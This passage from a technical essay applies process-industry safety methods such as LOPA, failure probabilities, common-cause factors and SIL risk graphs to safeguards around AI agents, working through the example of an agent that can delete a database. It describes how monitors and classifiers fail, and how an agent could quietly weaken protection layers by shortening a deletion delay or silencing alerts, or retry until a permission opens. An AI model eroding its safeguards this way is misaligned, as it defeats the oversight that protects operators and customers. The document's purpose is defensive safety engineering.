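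Koelemij argues as a general principle that an AI system in a chemical plant may optimise, advise or coordinate, but that the protection layers must remain outside its authority. It should not be able to alter shutdown logic, change the thresholds at which safety functions act, suppress those functions or bypass independent safeguards. Process engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so they never rely on a control function as its own last line of protection.

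He also worries that a manipulated AI system could make a series of small changes, each plausible on its own, that together leave the plant close to an accident. An agent with access to the storage platform's settings could similarly shorten the deletion delay from a week to a day in one task, then silence a noisy alert in another. A person might approve both changes without noticing that together they disable the layer.

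Koelemij goes further and requires protection layers to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same response. This seems too strict, because it would rule out every AI classifier and also human approvers, even though the process industry routinely counts operators' responses to alarms as a protection layer. LOPA can account for an unreliable layer by assigning it a high PFD. His argument for keeping safeguards beyond the agent's reach is stronger, because a PFD is meaningless for a layer that the agent can switch off.

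Simple safeguards are still preferable for the last layers. Engineers cannot inspect a large model closely enough to show that it will almost never fail, and testing alone cannot show this either. But they can surround the model with successively simpler components, ending with one that conventional methods can verify. For the database, a classifier could review commands first, a rule engine could then block those known to be dangerous, and the platform could refuse any deletion that lacks a separate person's credential. Most of the claimed risk reduction would then come from the parts that engineers understand best.

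### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers cannot remove some shared causes of failure, so they estimate their effect, usually with the *beta-factor model*. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components together, and the remaining failures are assumed to be independent.

exida, a functional safety company, gives a simplified formula for two redundant sensors, either of which can trigger the protection:

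average PFD = ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The first term is the chance that both sensors have failed separately, and the second is the chance that a common cause has disabled both. A sensor that fails dangerously once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and is tested every year has an average PFD of 0.01. Two such sensors would have an average PFD of about 0.00013 if they were fully independent, but 0.0011, about eight times higher, if 10% of failures had a common cause. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from the second term, so reducing separate failures would hardly help.

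A classifier does not wear out between tests, so a simpler version suits the database example. If the approver and the classifier each miss 1 bad command in 10, the chance that both miss is:

β × 0.1 + ((1 − β) × 0.1)²

The next table shows the effect on the whole calculation, with the deletion delay still independent and its PFD still 0.01. The values of β are assumptions.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Chance that both miss | Database losses per year |
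|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 (the target) |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.00018 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.00053 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With β at 0.5, the company would lose its records about five times as often as planned. A cause like the misleading "test" label could make β this large, since it would deceive any approver or classifier that relied on it.

If the company added a third checker that also missed 1 in 10 bad commands, and β were 0.1, about 1.1% of bad commands would get past all three, compared with 0.1% if the checkers were independent. The basic model uses the same β for three components as for two, which is a known weakness. The actual rate might be lower than 1.1% if the third checker used different evidence, or higher if it were another copy of the same classifier.

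SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers several established methods that plants use to choose β, including the one in IEC 61508. These methods suit physical equipment, where engineers can ask about shared features such as mounting points or maintenance crews. For two AI monitors, a company would need to test both on the same bad commands and count how often they fail together, which researchers have begun to do.

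### Layers that cover different hazards

In the three-layer architecture from Bensalem and colleagues, each layer guards against a different hazard, so all three have to succeed. They argue that this division is unavoidable because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. Before the robot leaves, the first layer can reject a plan that would disturb people during rest periods. Staff may have closed one of the rooms for a clinical procedure, and only sensor data can show this, so the second layer has to block that visit. A resident may then step into the corridor, and the third layer must stop the robot at once, because checking the original plan could not prevent a collision.

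The same reasoning applies to the database agent. A reviewer can confirm in advance that the user wants test data cleared, but the agent may be connected to a different database when the command runs. Reviewing the plan and checking the connection catch different mistakes, so a company that counted them as two chances to catch the same one would be overconfident.

Bensalem and colleagues give the three layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, based loosely on published results. For the second layer, for instance, they note that language models without a dedicated check failed to recognise about 12% of ordinary requests outside their permitted scope and about 71% of disguised ones. They assume that a purpose-built check would have a failure rate somewhat below 12%.

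If the layers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three succeed is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79

The robot would therefore violate at least one requirement in about a fifth of its tasks. Three redundant layers with the same failure rates would give a very different result, because an accident would require all of them to fail:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004

They would miss only 1 dangerous event in 2,500. An analyst who treated the robot's layers as redundant would badly underestimate the risk.

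In the robot's architecture, it also matters which layer a company improves, because one weak layer limits the whole system. If the second layer's success probability falls to 0.75, raising the other two to 0.99 still leaves the guaranteed overall probability at 0.73, below the original 0.77. In LOPA, by contrast, halving any layer's PFD halves the frequency of harm.

Shared causes of failure have opposite effects in the two arrangements. If the robot's individual success probabilities stay fixed, fewer tasks fail when the failures coincide, and the overall probability of success could be as high as 0.90. exida describes the same effect for a pair of sensors that must both work, where a higher β slightly improves the calculated PFD. Bensalem and colleagues can therefore say that their guarantee may be too cautious when several layers share a language model. In LOPA, a shared model could cause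 the three redundant layers to miss as many as 1 dangerous event in 20 instead of 1 in 2,500.

One of the paper's formulas adds the chances that pairs of layers fail together and presents the result, 0.830, as a lower bound on safety. The exact value from the same inputs is 0.826, so the formula gives an upper bound and needs correcting before anyone uses it. The paper warns that the formula's result can mislead and should not serve as a certificate. The paper's most favourable estimate, 0.857, assumes that the first layer removes difficult plans and so makes the later layers' work easier, which a company would have to confirm with its own data.

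Companies can combine the two arrangements by giving each requirement its own redundant layers. If every requirement in the robot example had a second, independent check that missed 1 failure in 10, the overall probability of success would rise from about 0.79 to 0.98. For the database agent, a company would write a separate LOPA scenario for each kind of mistake, credit only the layers that could catch that mistake, and then add up the resulting frequencies.

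## How a layer is credited with a failure probability

The database calculation used guesses for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer: 0.1 for the approver, 0.1 for the classifier and 0.01 for the deletion delay. Engineers in process plants take their figures from generic tables, tests or operating history, and a figure from any of these sources is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

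### Generic tables

The quickest way to credit a layer is to look up a typical value. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. An analyst who uses this figure assumes their own operator is typical, with a clear alarm, enough time and no other emergency to handle. Analysts should check this assumption, but in studies of fuel tanks they have often used such values without justifying them.

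Agents' safeguards have no established table of this kind, but researchers have begun to borrow values from benchmarks. Bensalem and colleagues base the first layer of their care robot on ShieldAgent, a guard for web agents that scored 90.1% for "rule recall" on a benchmark covering six web environments. Only as an illustration, they give the layer a success probability of 0.95, which implies about half the failure rate that score would suggest. A company that used the same figure for a guard on database commands would be assuming that the guard works better there than it did on the websites where it was tested.

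### Silent faults and test intervals

A shut-off valve may stick open and stay that way for years, because nobody notices until staff test it or need it. Suppose such faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the valve every T years. When a fault occurs, it lasts on average for half the interval before a test reveals it, so:

average PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

HSE gives the example of a valve whose failure modes add up to 0.016 failures a year. If the plant shuts down for testing only every four years, the valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.032. Yearly tests would reduce it to 0.008. The formula is valid only if the PFD is small and each test reveals every fault.

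Some tests don't find every fault. Staff can move the valve part of the way without stopping the plant, which reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid but not a valve that fails to close completely. In HSE's example, 0.007 of the 0.016 failures a year would still go unnoticed until the next shutdown. These failures alone add 0.014 to the PFD, however often staff do the partial test. Automatic diagnostics can also find faults early, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) says a designer can take credit for both diagnostics and periodic tests.

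An agent's monitor can fail silently too. Suppose a software update breaks the connection to the classifier about once every two years, and the harness lets commands through when the classifier doesn't respond. If the company checks the connection monthly, this fault adds 0.5 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.02, to the classifier's PFD. Sending a harmless test deletion every day would cut that to about 0.0007. More frequent checks don't reduce the number of commands that a working classifier misclassifies.

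### Layers that have to act often

LOPA multiplies the frequency of demands by the PFD, but for equipment like the valve this works only if demands are rare. With one demand every ten years, the result is 0.1 × 0.032, or 0.0032 accidents a year. With 100 demands a year, the result is 3.2 accidents a year, which can't be right because the valve breaks only about once in 60 years. The first demand after the valve breaks would reveal the fault, and staff would repair it before restarting the plant, so the accident rate can't exceed the rate at which the valve breaks.

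The probability of failure on demand (PFD) scale for safety integrity levels (SILs) covers only low-demand mode, in which a function has to act no more than once a year. Above that rate, IEC 61508 uses the scale of dangerous failures per hour. Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

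| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

There is no SIL 0. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that even the weakest safety function must fail no more than once in ten demands, or once in 100,000 hours if it acts often.

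An agent that issues one bad deletion command a year just qualifies as low demand. Suppose it issues one a week instead, and the classifier is the first layer to check it. The classifier could then miss only one command in 11 years, or about 1 in 600, to reach the bottom of SIL 1. With a PFD of 0.1, it would miss about five a year.

Unlike the valve, a classifier can misjudge one command and handle the next correctly, so its misses increase in proportion to the demands. For this kind of layer, an analyst can multiply the demand rate by the PFD however high the rate is, provided they do not label the result with a SIL from the low-demand scale.

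### Counting failures in tests

To find out how often a working classifier is wrong, a company has to give it bad commands and count the misses. If the classifier's PFD is *p*, the chance that it stops *n* independent bad commands in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a PFD of 0.1, this chance falls to about 5% after 29 commands. A company that has run 30 tests without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the PFD is at most 0.1. More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the PFD is about 3 ÷ *n*. The next table shows what this requires.

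| PFD to demonstrate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free tests at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 47 | 7 months |
| 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 6 years |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 58 years |

Testers can run 3,000 commands through a classifier in an afternoon. The deletion delay is much harder to test because it depends on someone noticing an alert and cancelling the deletion. Weekly drills would take almost six years to support the failure probability of 0.01 in the database example. By then staff would have had far more practice than real alerts would give them, or they might have started to assume that every alert was a drill.

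A layer's true PFD also has to be considerably lower than the claimed PFD for the layer to have a good chance of passing. If its true PFD is 0.01, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure. If its true PFD is 0.001, the chance is 74%.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out what such a claim assumes. The test commands must be a random sample of those the layer will face in use, the system must stay the same and reset between tests, and someone must judge each result correctly. In a simplified case where the layer always responds to the same command in the same way, the PFD is the total share of demands on which it fails:

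PFD = Σ (share of demands that are *x*) × (1 if the layer fails on *x*, otherwise 0)

Suppose a classifier blocks every deletion command that an agent types directly but misses every one inside a script. If 5% of the agent's deletion commands are inside scripts, the classifier's PFD is 0.05. At another company, where 40% are inside scripts, the same classifier has a PFD of 0.4. If the test set contained only typed commands, the classifier would pass every test and the problem would go undetected at both companies.

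The tests must also be independent. A tester who writes ten bad commands and rewords each one 30 times has 300 tests but may learn little more than from ten. If the developer changes the classifier to fix a miss after test 200, the count has to start again, because the first 200 results came from a different classifier.

Developers usually test to find faults, so they choose difficult or suspicious cases, and their failure counts don't show how often the system would fail in ordinary use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers can still estimate reliability from difficult cases if they know how common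 each kind is in use and weight the results accordingly.

Testers must also decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If five kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 agent sessions, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 0.5%.

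Developers tend to check this figure repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. Li and colleagues derive a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks, and they test it on records of real coding agents. The basic bound assumes that test tasks are independent samples from the tasks the agent will get after release. They extend it to handle known differences between the two sets of tasks and imperfect automatic labelling.

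This bound is more useful for estimating the frequency of initiating events than a layer's PFD. It also applies per session, so a developer who stopped testing when the bound reached 0.1% could still expect up to ten sessions with an unfamiliar failure among the first 10,000.

### Operating history

Experience with real demands avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. A SINTEF guideline for oil and gas installations covers how to classify reported failures, recalculate failure rates from them and adjust the intervals between tests. The guideline works best where an installation has many similar devices, because experience accumulates much faster across many devices than from one.

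A company that sees one bad command to its database a year would need 30 years without the layer missing one to support a PFD of 0.1. A vendor with 10,000 such customers would see 30 bad commands in about a day. But pooling the customers' records assumes that they use the same version, with similar settings, for similar work. As the example with scripts showed, a good average can hide a few customers for whom the layer hardly works.

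The vendor also has to notice the classifier's misses. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion and someone cancels it during the delay, no data is lost and perhaps nobody reports the miss. A vendor that counted only lost databases would make the classifier look far better than it is.

### The 0.1 cap on ordinary control systems

The process industry credits an ordinary control system with a risk reduction of at most 10 per layer, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1, even if a plant's records show far fewer failures. To claim a lower PFD, the company must design and manage the system to the safety standard. HSE has a similar threshold for systems that act continuously. A control system that a company relies on to fail less than once in 100,000 hours is safety-related, and the company has to treat it as such.

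The cap makes sense because records only include faults that past conditions triggered under the settings then in use. Engineers change control systems often, and one careless change can make years of good records irrelevant. The cap limits how much risk reduction is lost from the analysis when that happens.

In the database example, the approver and the classifier are already at 0.1, but the deletion delay is at 0.01. The storage platform is ordinary commercial software, so under the process industry's rule the company could claim only 0.1 for it:

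1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 losses a year

This is ten times the target. The rule does not bind software companies, and a well-tested delay may have a PFD of 0.01. But a company that wants to claim that figure should be able to explain why its platform deserves more trust than a refinery's control system.

### Can software have a failure probability at all?

Critics argue that a failure probability means little for software because software faults are systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* adds that trying to measure safety through random failures would not uncover the design problems that make software fail.

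Zhao answers that the uncertainty lies in the inputs. Nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger faults or which ones will arrive next, and a probability can describe both kinds of ignorance. This seems right, and it explains why the calculation with typed commands and scripts makes sense even if the classifier is perfectly predictable. The critics are right that a miss rate does not explain the misses, and a company needs to understand their cause to improve the layer. But it still needs the rate to decide whether it can rely on the layer.

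IEC 61508 recommends stricter development methods at higher SILs. Redmill (2000) warns against concluding that a function has achieved a SIL because its developer followed the methods recommended for that SIL. The methods only make faults less likely. Redmill thinks they provide some evidence, but usually too little to show that the failure rate is as low as the SIL requires.

He also found people making the opposite mistake of estimating a low failure rate and claiming the SIL without having followed the methods. Someone had told him that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard of the time allowed such combinations under strict conditions, including independence, but IEC 61508 did not.

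Redmill adds that a safety system can create hazards of its own. A fire system might release smothering gas into a room full of people when there is no fire. Similarly, a monitor could wrongly block one step of a database migration after the agent has completed the others, leaving customer records inconsistent. The PFD does not measure false alarms, so the company would have to analyse them as separate scenarios.

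Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, goes further than Redmill and finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended methods to the failure rates. One reason is that faults tend to increase in proportion to the length of a program. The same methods might leave 3 faults in 1,000 lines of code and 3,000 in a million, so the two programs could have very different failure rates.

### Bishop's bound on the failure rate

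Bishop offers a way to connect faults with failures. Suppose testers run a program for a time *T* under realistic and unchanging conditions. It starts with *N* faults, and developers remove each one after it has caused *d* failures. The failure rate λ at the end is then at most:

λ ≤ *N* × *d* ÷ (*e* × *T*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The reason is easiest to see when developers fix each fault after its first failure, so that *d* is 1. Testing quickly exposes a fault that causes frequent failures. A fault that almost never causes one will probably survive, but it does little harm. The worst faults are in between, causing about one failure per test period, and each contributes at most 1 ÷ (*e* × *T*) to the expected failure rate.

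He applies this to a real safety-related system with 200,000 lines of new code, whose developers had followed a process suitable for SIL 1. They found 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous. From the rate at which they were finding faults, Bishop and his colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 remained when final testing began, including one or two dangerous ones. After 1,060 hours of testing, the bound for one dangerous fault is:

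1 ÷ (2.718 × 1,060) ≈ 0.00035 dangerous failures per hour

This is one dangerous failure in about 2,880 hours, or one in 1,440 hours if two faults remained. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, so the guarantee fell short by a factor of 35 to 70. To reach SIL 1 with one dangerous fault left, the developers would have had to test for more than four years.

The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which fits Bishop's view that the bound is pessimistic. But 3,000 hours is far too short to show that the system met SIL 1. It was acceptable in practice because other safeguards could prevent or limit the harm from its failures.

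Bishop concludes that small programs are much easier to justify. With the same process, he would expect only about 0.05 dangerous faults to remain in 10,000 lines of code, or about a 5% chance that there are any. After 10,000 hours of testing, the bound would be one dangerous failure in about 540,000 hours, comfortably within SIL 1.

### Layers that rely on a language model

Bishop's method is hard to apply to a language model because a model has no countable list of faults, and developers usually can't remove one error without affecting others. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains that retraining changes a model's behaviour across all inputs, including ones it handled correctly before. Adelard, the safety consultancy where Bishop worked when he wrote his article, prepared the study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

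Engineers can still count misses in tests, but the results are weaker evidence about untested inputs. In conventional software, engineers can test values near a boundary and reasonably infer what happens between them. Adelard warns that AI systems can fail far from any boundary that a tester would think to check. A classifier might block a deletion command but allow the same command with a different comment beside it. The 3 ÷ *n* rule can hold without smooth behaviour if the test sample is random and realistic, but possibly nobody knows what such a sample looks like for rare bad commands.

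Some models also report how confident they are in an answer. Adelard says that these values should not be used as probabilities in reliability calculations, so a monitor that is 99% confident should not be credited with a PFD of 0.01. There is little evidence that the values match how often the model is right.

Updates are a particular problem for agents because vendors replace models often. According to Adelard, test results apply only to the version tested. If a vendor updates a classifier every three months, most versions will face no real demand at a company with one bad command a year. The company can rerun its 300 tests after each update at little cost, but if the vendor trains or tunes the classifier on those tests, they will no longer show how it handles new commands. Zhao notes that conventional software engineering has conservative methods for carrying some evidence from one version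 to the next, but a company would have to justify using them after a major change to a model.

An attacker can make a layer fail much more often than its measured failure probability suggests. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, separates the inputs expected in normal operation from those an adversary might choose, such as a road sign altered with stickers. If a classifier misses 1 bad command in 100 and an attacker can try 100 unrelated variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. The attacker can then reuse the one that worked, and the classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) against that attack is close to 1.

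Zhao therefore limits his claims to reliability and leaves security to a separate argument. For the database, that would mean writing separate scenarios for attacks and giving the classifier no credit in them.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

The IET doubts that tests alone can demonstrate any PFD in the range of the four SILs (0.1 to 0.00001). This is probably too pessimistic for a PFD of 0.1 against a well-defined mistake such as deleting the wrong database, since 30 realistic and independent tests would be enough. The doubt is much more reasonable at 0.001, because even a small difference between the tests and real use could invalidate the result.

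The IET describes an order of preference for AI in safety-related systems, taken from a 2024 technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Engineers should apply existing safety standards wherever they can, since much of an AI system is conventional software. Where they can't, they should identify the principles behind the standards and show that the AI system satisfies them in another way. If that also fails, they should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety, or add safeguards or human oversight.

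Adelard's 2026 study concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve as low a probability of failure on demand (PFD) as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. Nuclear operators in the UK normally justify software with evidence of good development practice and an independent assessment of the finished product. Both are harder for AI, because developers have few settled practices to follow and assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside.

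The study shifts the safety argument from the model to the whole system. Adelard would accept an AI component if the system can tolerate its failures, if other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or if the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. Adelard is most cautious about fully autonomous systems, which choose long sequences of actions themselves, and expects them to be acceptable only where every possible action is safe, for example when a robot works in an enclosed space where it can't harm anyone. A coding agent in a sandbox without production credentials is in a similar position.

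### Crediting the database's layers

Both documents favour placing a simpler safeguard around the AI. The IET says that many systems will need a fixed, rule-based layer to keep the AI within safe limits, and Adelard recommends limits that do not rely on AI. Such limits have a drawback, since a rule that blocks every production deletion also blocks the legitimate ones.

A company might instead claim little for each layer, such as a PFD of 0.1. It would then need four independent layers to get from one bad command a year to the target of 0.0001 losses a year. The process industry's limits on shared control systems make this difficult. Under those limits, the harness can supply only one layer because it passed on the bad command, and the storage platform can supply two. With three layers at 0.1, the company would still lose its records 0.001 times a year.

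Crediting a layer with the upper confidence bound from its tests, rather than the observed miss rate, could build in a margin. If a classifier misses 2 of 100 bad commands, its observed miss rate is 0.02, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.06. The margin accounts for chance variation in the test results, but not for unrealistic tests or a later update to the model.

The most promising way to close the gap is to make one layer simple enough to justify a lower PFD. Suppose the platform refuses to delete a production database without a credential that only a second person holds. If this lock had a PFD of 0.01, the harness and the deletion delay could remain at 0.1 each and the company would meet its target:

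1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 losses a year

The lock's decision depends only on which database the command would delete and which credential comes with it. Engineers can inspect the code and test almost every combination of the two. If the lock has 200 lines of code and as many dangerous faults per line as Bishop's example had before final testing, the chance that it contains such a fault is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500.

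That estimate covers only the lock's code. Someone may label the production database as a test database, or leave the second person's credential in a file the agent can read. Mistakes like these could easily be more common than 1 in 100, so the company would need to check the labels and credentials regularly before claiming a PFD of 0.01.

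## Risk graphs for grading permissions and autonomy

A company may give its agents hundreds of permissions, and analyzing each one with layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would take a long time. Process engineers have the same problem in plants with many safety functions, and some use a risk graph instead of LOPA or before it. They choose a class for each of four risk factors, follow the matching branches of a diagram, and read the required safety integrity level (SIL) at the end.

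### The graph for process plants

The risk graph first appeared in a German standard, DIN V 19250, and machine builders used it before the process industry did. Torres-Echeverria (2014), in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, summarises the example in the process standard, IEC 61511. It has these classes, if the adjustable demand rate takes its simplest values:

| Factor | Classes |
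|---|---|
| Consequence (C) | CA: minor injury. CB: 0.01 to 0.1 expected deaths. CC: 0.1 to 1. CD: more than 1 |
| Exposure (F) | FA: someone is in the danger zone less than 10% of the time. FB: 10% or more |
| Avoidance (P) | PA: people could avoid the harm. PB: they probably could not |
| Demand rate (W) | W1: less than 0.1 a year. W2: 0.1 to 1. W3: 1 to 10 |

Engineers calculate the expected deaths by multiplying the number of people in the area by their vulnerability. For three people near a small leak, with a vulnerability of 0.01, the result is 0.03 (consequence class CB). If a vessel ruptures beside them, their vulnerability is 1 and the result is 3 (class CD).

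Engineers may choose PA only if something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed, there are independent means of shutting down the plant or escaping, and the operator has more than an hour, or clearly enough time, to act.

The worst path (CD, FB and PB) requires SIL 3 for W1 and SIL 4 for W2. For W3, a single safety function is not enough. A hazard that could cause only minor injuries never requires a SIL. The standard mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, but according to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), companies may also apply it to protecting assets, which could include a database.

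### Scores for machinery

IEC 62061, a standard for machinery, replaces the branches with scores. Engineers score exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the difficulty of avoiding harm, and add the three. They then read the total against severity. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, gives the matrix:

| Severity | Total 3–4 | 5–7 | 8–10 | 11–13 | 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
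| 4: death, loss of an eye or arm | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| 3: broken limb, loss of a finger | None | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 2: injury that needs a doctor | None | None | Other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 1: injury that needs first aid | None | None | None | Other measures | SIL 1 |

Her example is a saw with a door that workers occasionally open to remove metal shavings. The blade could kill someone or cut off an arm, so the severity is 4. Exposure scores 4, the event is "possible" (3) and workers could "rarely" avoid the harm (3). These last three scores add up to 10, which gives SIL 2 at that severity. If the team called the event "likely" instead of "possible", the total would be 11 and the door would need SIL 3.

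An example in the automation company Pilz's *IEC 62061* is just as close to a boundary. A hazard with severity 3 scores 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and requires SIL 3, while a score of 13 would require SIL 2.

### A graph for agent permissions

An analyst could use the same four factors for an agent. Consequence would cover how many people the action affects and whether anyone can reverse the harm. Exposure would be the share of time the permission is live. Avoidance would be the chance that someone notices the action and stops or undoes it before it causes harm.

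The demand rate is harder to translate. In the process graph, W counts only the hazards that get past the plant's other safeguards. Torres-Echeverria cites Clive De Salis, who wrote a guide to risk graphs for chemical engineers and found that people struggle to estimate this rate. De Salis's graph starts from the initiating event instead. That seems sensible for an agent too, so W below counts harmful attempts before any safeguard acts. The result is then the risk reduction that all the layers must supply together.

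Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, give the formula for calibrating a graph:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (exposure × chance of not avoiding the harm × demand rate)

They use the highest demand rate in each class, so the level is sufficient for every case in the class. The classes and values in the next table are illustrative. W4 is an addition, because an agent can make the same mistake far more often than ten times a year.

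| Factor | Class for an agent | Value in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | CA: the user can reverse it in minutes and nobody else notices | Tolerable 100 times a year |
| | CB: staff can reverse it within a day and it affects one team | Tolerable once a year |
| | CC: permanent, but affects few people | Tolerable 0.01 times a year |
| | CD: permanent and affects many customers | Tolerable 0.0001 times a year |
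| Exposure | FA: live less than 10% of the time | 0.1 |
| | FB: live 10% of the time or more | 1 |
| Avoidance | PA: someone could notice and stop it in time | 0.1 |
| | PB: nobody could be relied on to do so | 1 |
| Demand rate | W1, W2, W3, W4: below 0.1, below 1, below 10, up to 100 harmful attempts a year | 0.1, 1, 10, 100 |

The target for CD comes from the database example. The next table grades four permissions. Assurance level 1 means reducing risk by a factor of at least 10, level 2 by at least 100, and so on, as with SILs.

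| Permission | Ratings | Required PFD | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files that hold no secrets | CA, FB, PB, W4 | 1 | None |
| Edit program files, with review before release | CB, FB, PA, W4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Delete the production database after a delay | CD, FB, PA, W3 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Delete the production database at once | CD, FB, PB, W3 | 0.00001 | Above 4 |

The only difference between the last two permissions is the delay, which gives staff time to cancel. To justify PA, the company would need to meet three conditions similar to those for a plant. An alert must reach staff without going through the agent, staff must be able to cancel the deletion by a route the agent can't block, and the delay must be longer than any period when nobody is on duty. If the delay could run out over a weekend without anyone seeing the alert, the rating should be PB.

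The level for delayed deletion is also sensitive to the demand rate. The database example assumed one wrong deletion command a year, which is at the bottom of W3. At 0.9 a year, the rating would be W2 and the level would drop from 4 to 3. That difference, one wrong command in ten years, is too small for a company to measure.

LOPA does not have this jump. With one bad command a year and a 0.1 chance that nobody cancels it, the other layers need a combined PFD of 0.001, which is level 3. With 0.9 bad commands a year, they need about 0.0011. The graph's requirement for W3 is ten times stricter because the formula assumes ten bad commands a year. Designers could move the boundaries to 0.3 and 3 so that round estimates such as "once a year" fall well inside a class, but estimates near three a year would then have the same problem.

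A company could lower the level of either deletion permission by one if it enabled the permission less than 10% of the time, for example only during maintenance. The reduction is valid only if harmful attempts come at random times, but an agent whose command fails may retry until the permission is enabled. Baybutt, in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, describes a similar problem in plants, where operators may rarely be near the equipment but gather around it when something seems wrong.

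### Schemes that grade by authority

Other industries already take account of how much authority software has. The US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, combines the severity of an accident with a *software control category*, which describes how far the software can act before someone or something else can intervene. The two give a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding. A database agent would fit roughly as follows:

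| Arrangement | Control category | Index if the loss is catastrophic | Index if it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes at once | Autonomous | 1 | 1 |
| A delay lets staff cancel | Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 |
| A person must complete the command, with redundant safeguards | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 |
| The agent only recommends deletions | Influential | 3 | 4 |

The index sets a *level of rigour*, meaning the analysis and testing developers must do. For index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. For index 2, they may omit the code analysis. The standard takes this approach because engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software "in the same manner as hardware", according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a software testing company.

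This avoids having to find a PFD for a language model, but it raises two other problems. Engineers can't analyse a model's weights as they would analyse code, so some of the required work has no obvious equivalent. The category also depends on whether a person can intervene, not on how often that person would catch a mistake, so an agent could get the same index whether its approver checks carefully or accepts everything.

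ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates how likely people are to avoid harm by intervening. Engineers classify how severe an injury could be, how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily drivers could avoid the harm, which the standard calls *controllability*. In the easiest of the three main controllability classes, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm. In the next, at least 90% could, and in the hardest, fewer than 90% could. Together, the three ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is sufficient or the function needs an automotive safety integrity level from A to D.

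Each step in controllability changes the result by one level, unless it is already at the lowest. If staff miss 1 deletion alert in 20, they can avoid 95% of the losses, which corresponds to the middle controllability class. A safeguard that would otherwise need level D would then need level C. The scheme does not rate how often the fault occurs. This makes it easier to apply to agents, whose fault rates are hard to obtain, but an agent that attempts a wrong deletion every day would get the same level as one that does so once in ten years.

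ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the 2024 technical report behind the IET's order of preference for AI in safety systems. Its three classes of AI technology follow that order: existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, engineers need other methods for class II, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The report separately grades how a system uses the AI:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety-related system.
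- Level B: engineers use the AI only to develop that system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI is outside the safety function, and separation prevents it from affecting it.

A classifier that a company credits as a protection layer would be at level A. A coding agent that can change the storage platform's deletion settings would be at level C, and the same agent without access to those settings could be at level D. These levels are useful for deciding which parts of a deployment need safety evidence, but they do not specify how much risk reduction each part must supply.

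### Why autonomy alone does not give an assurance level
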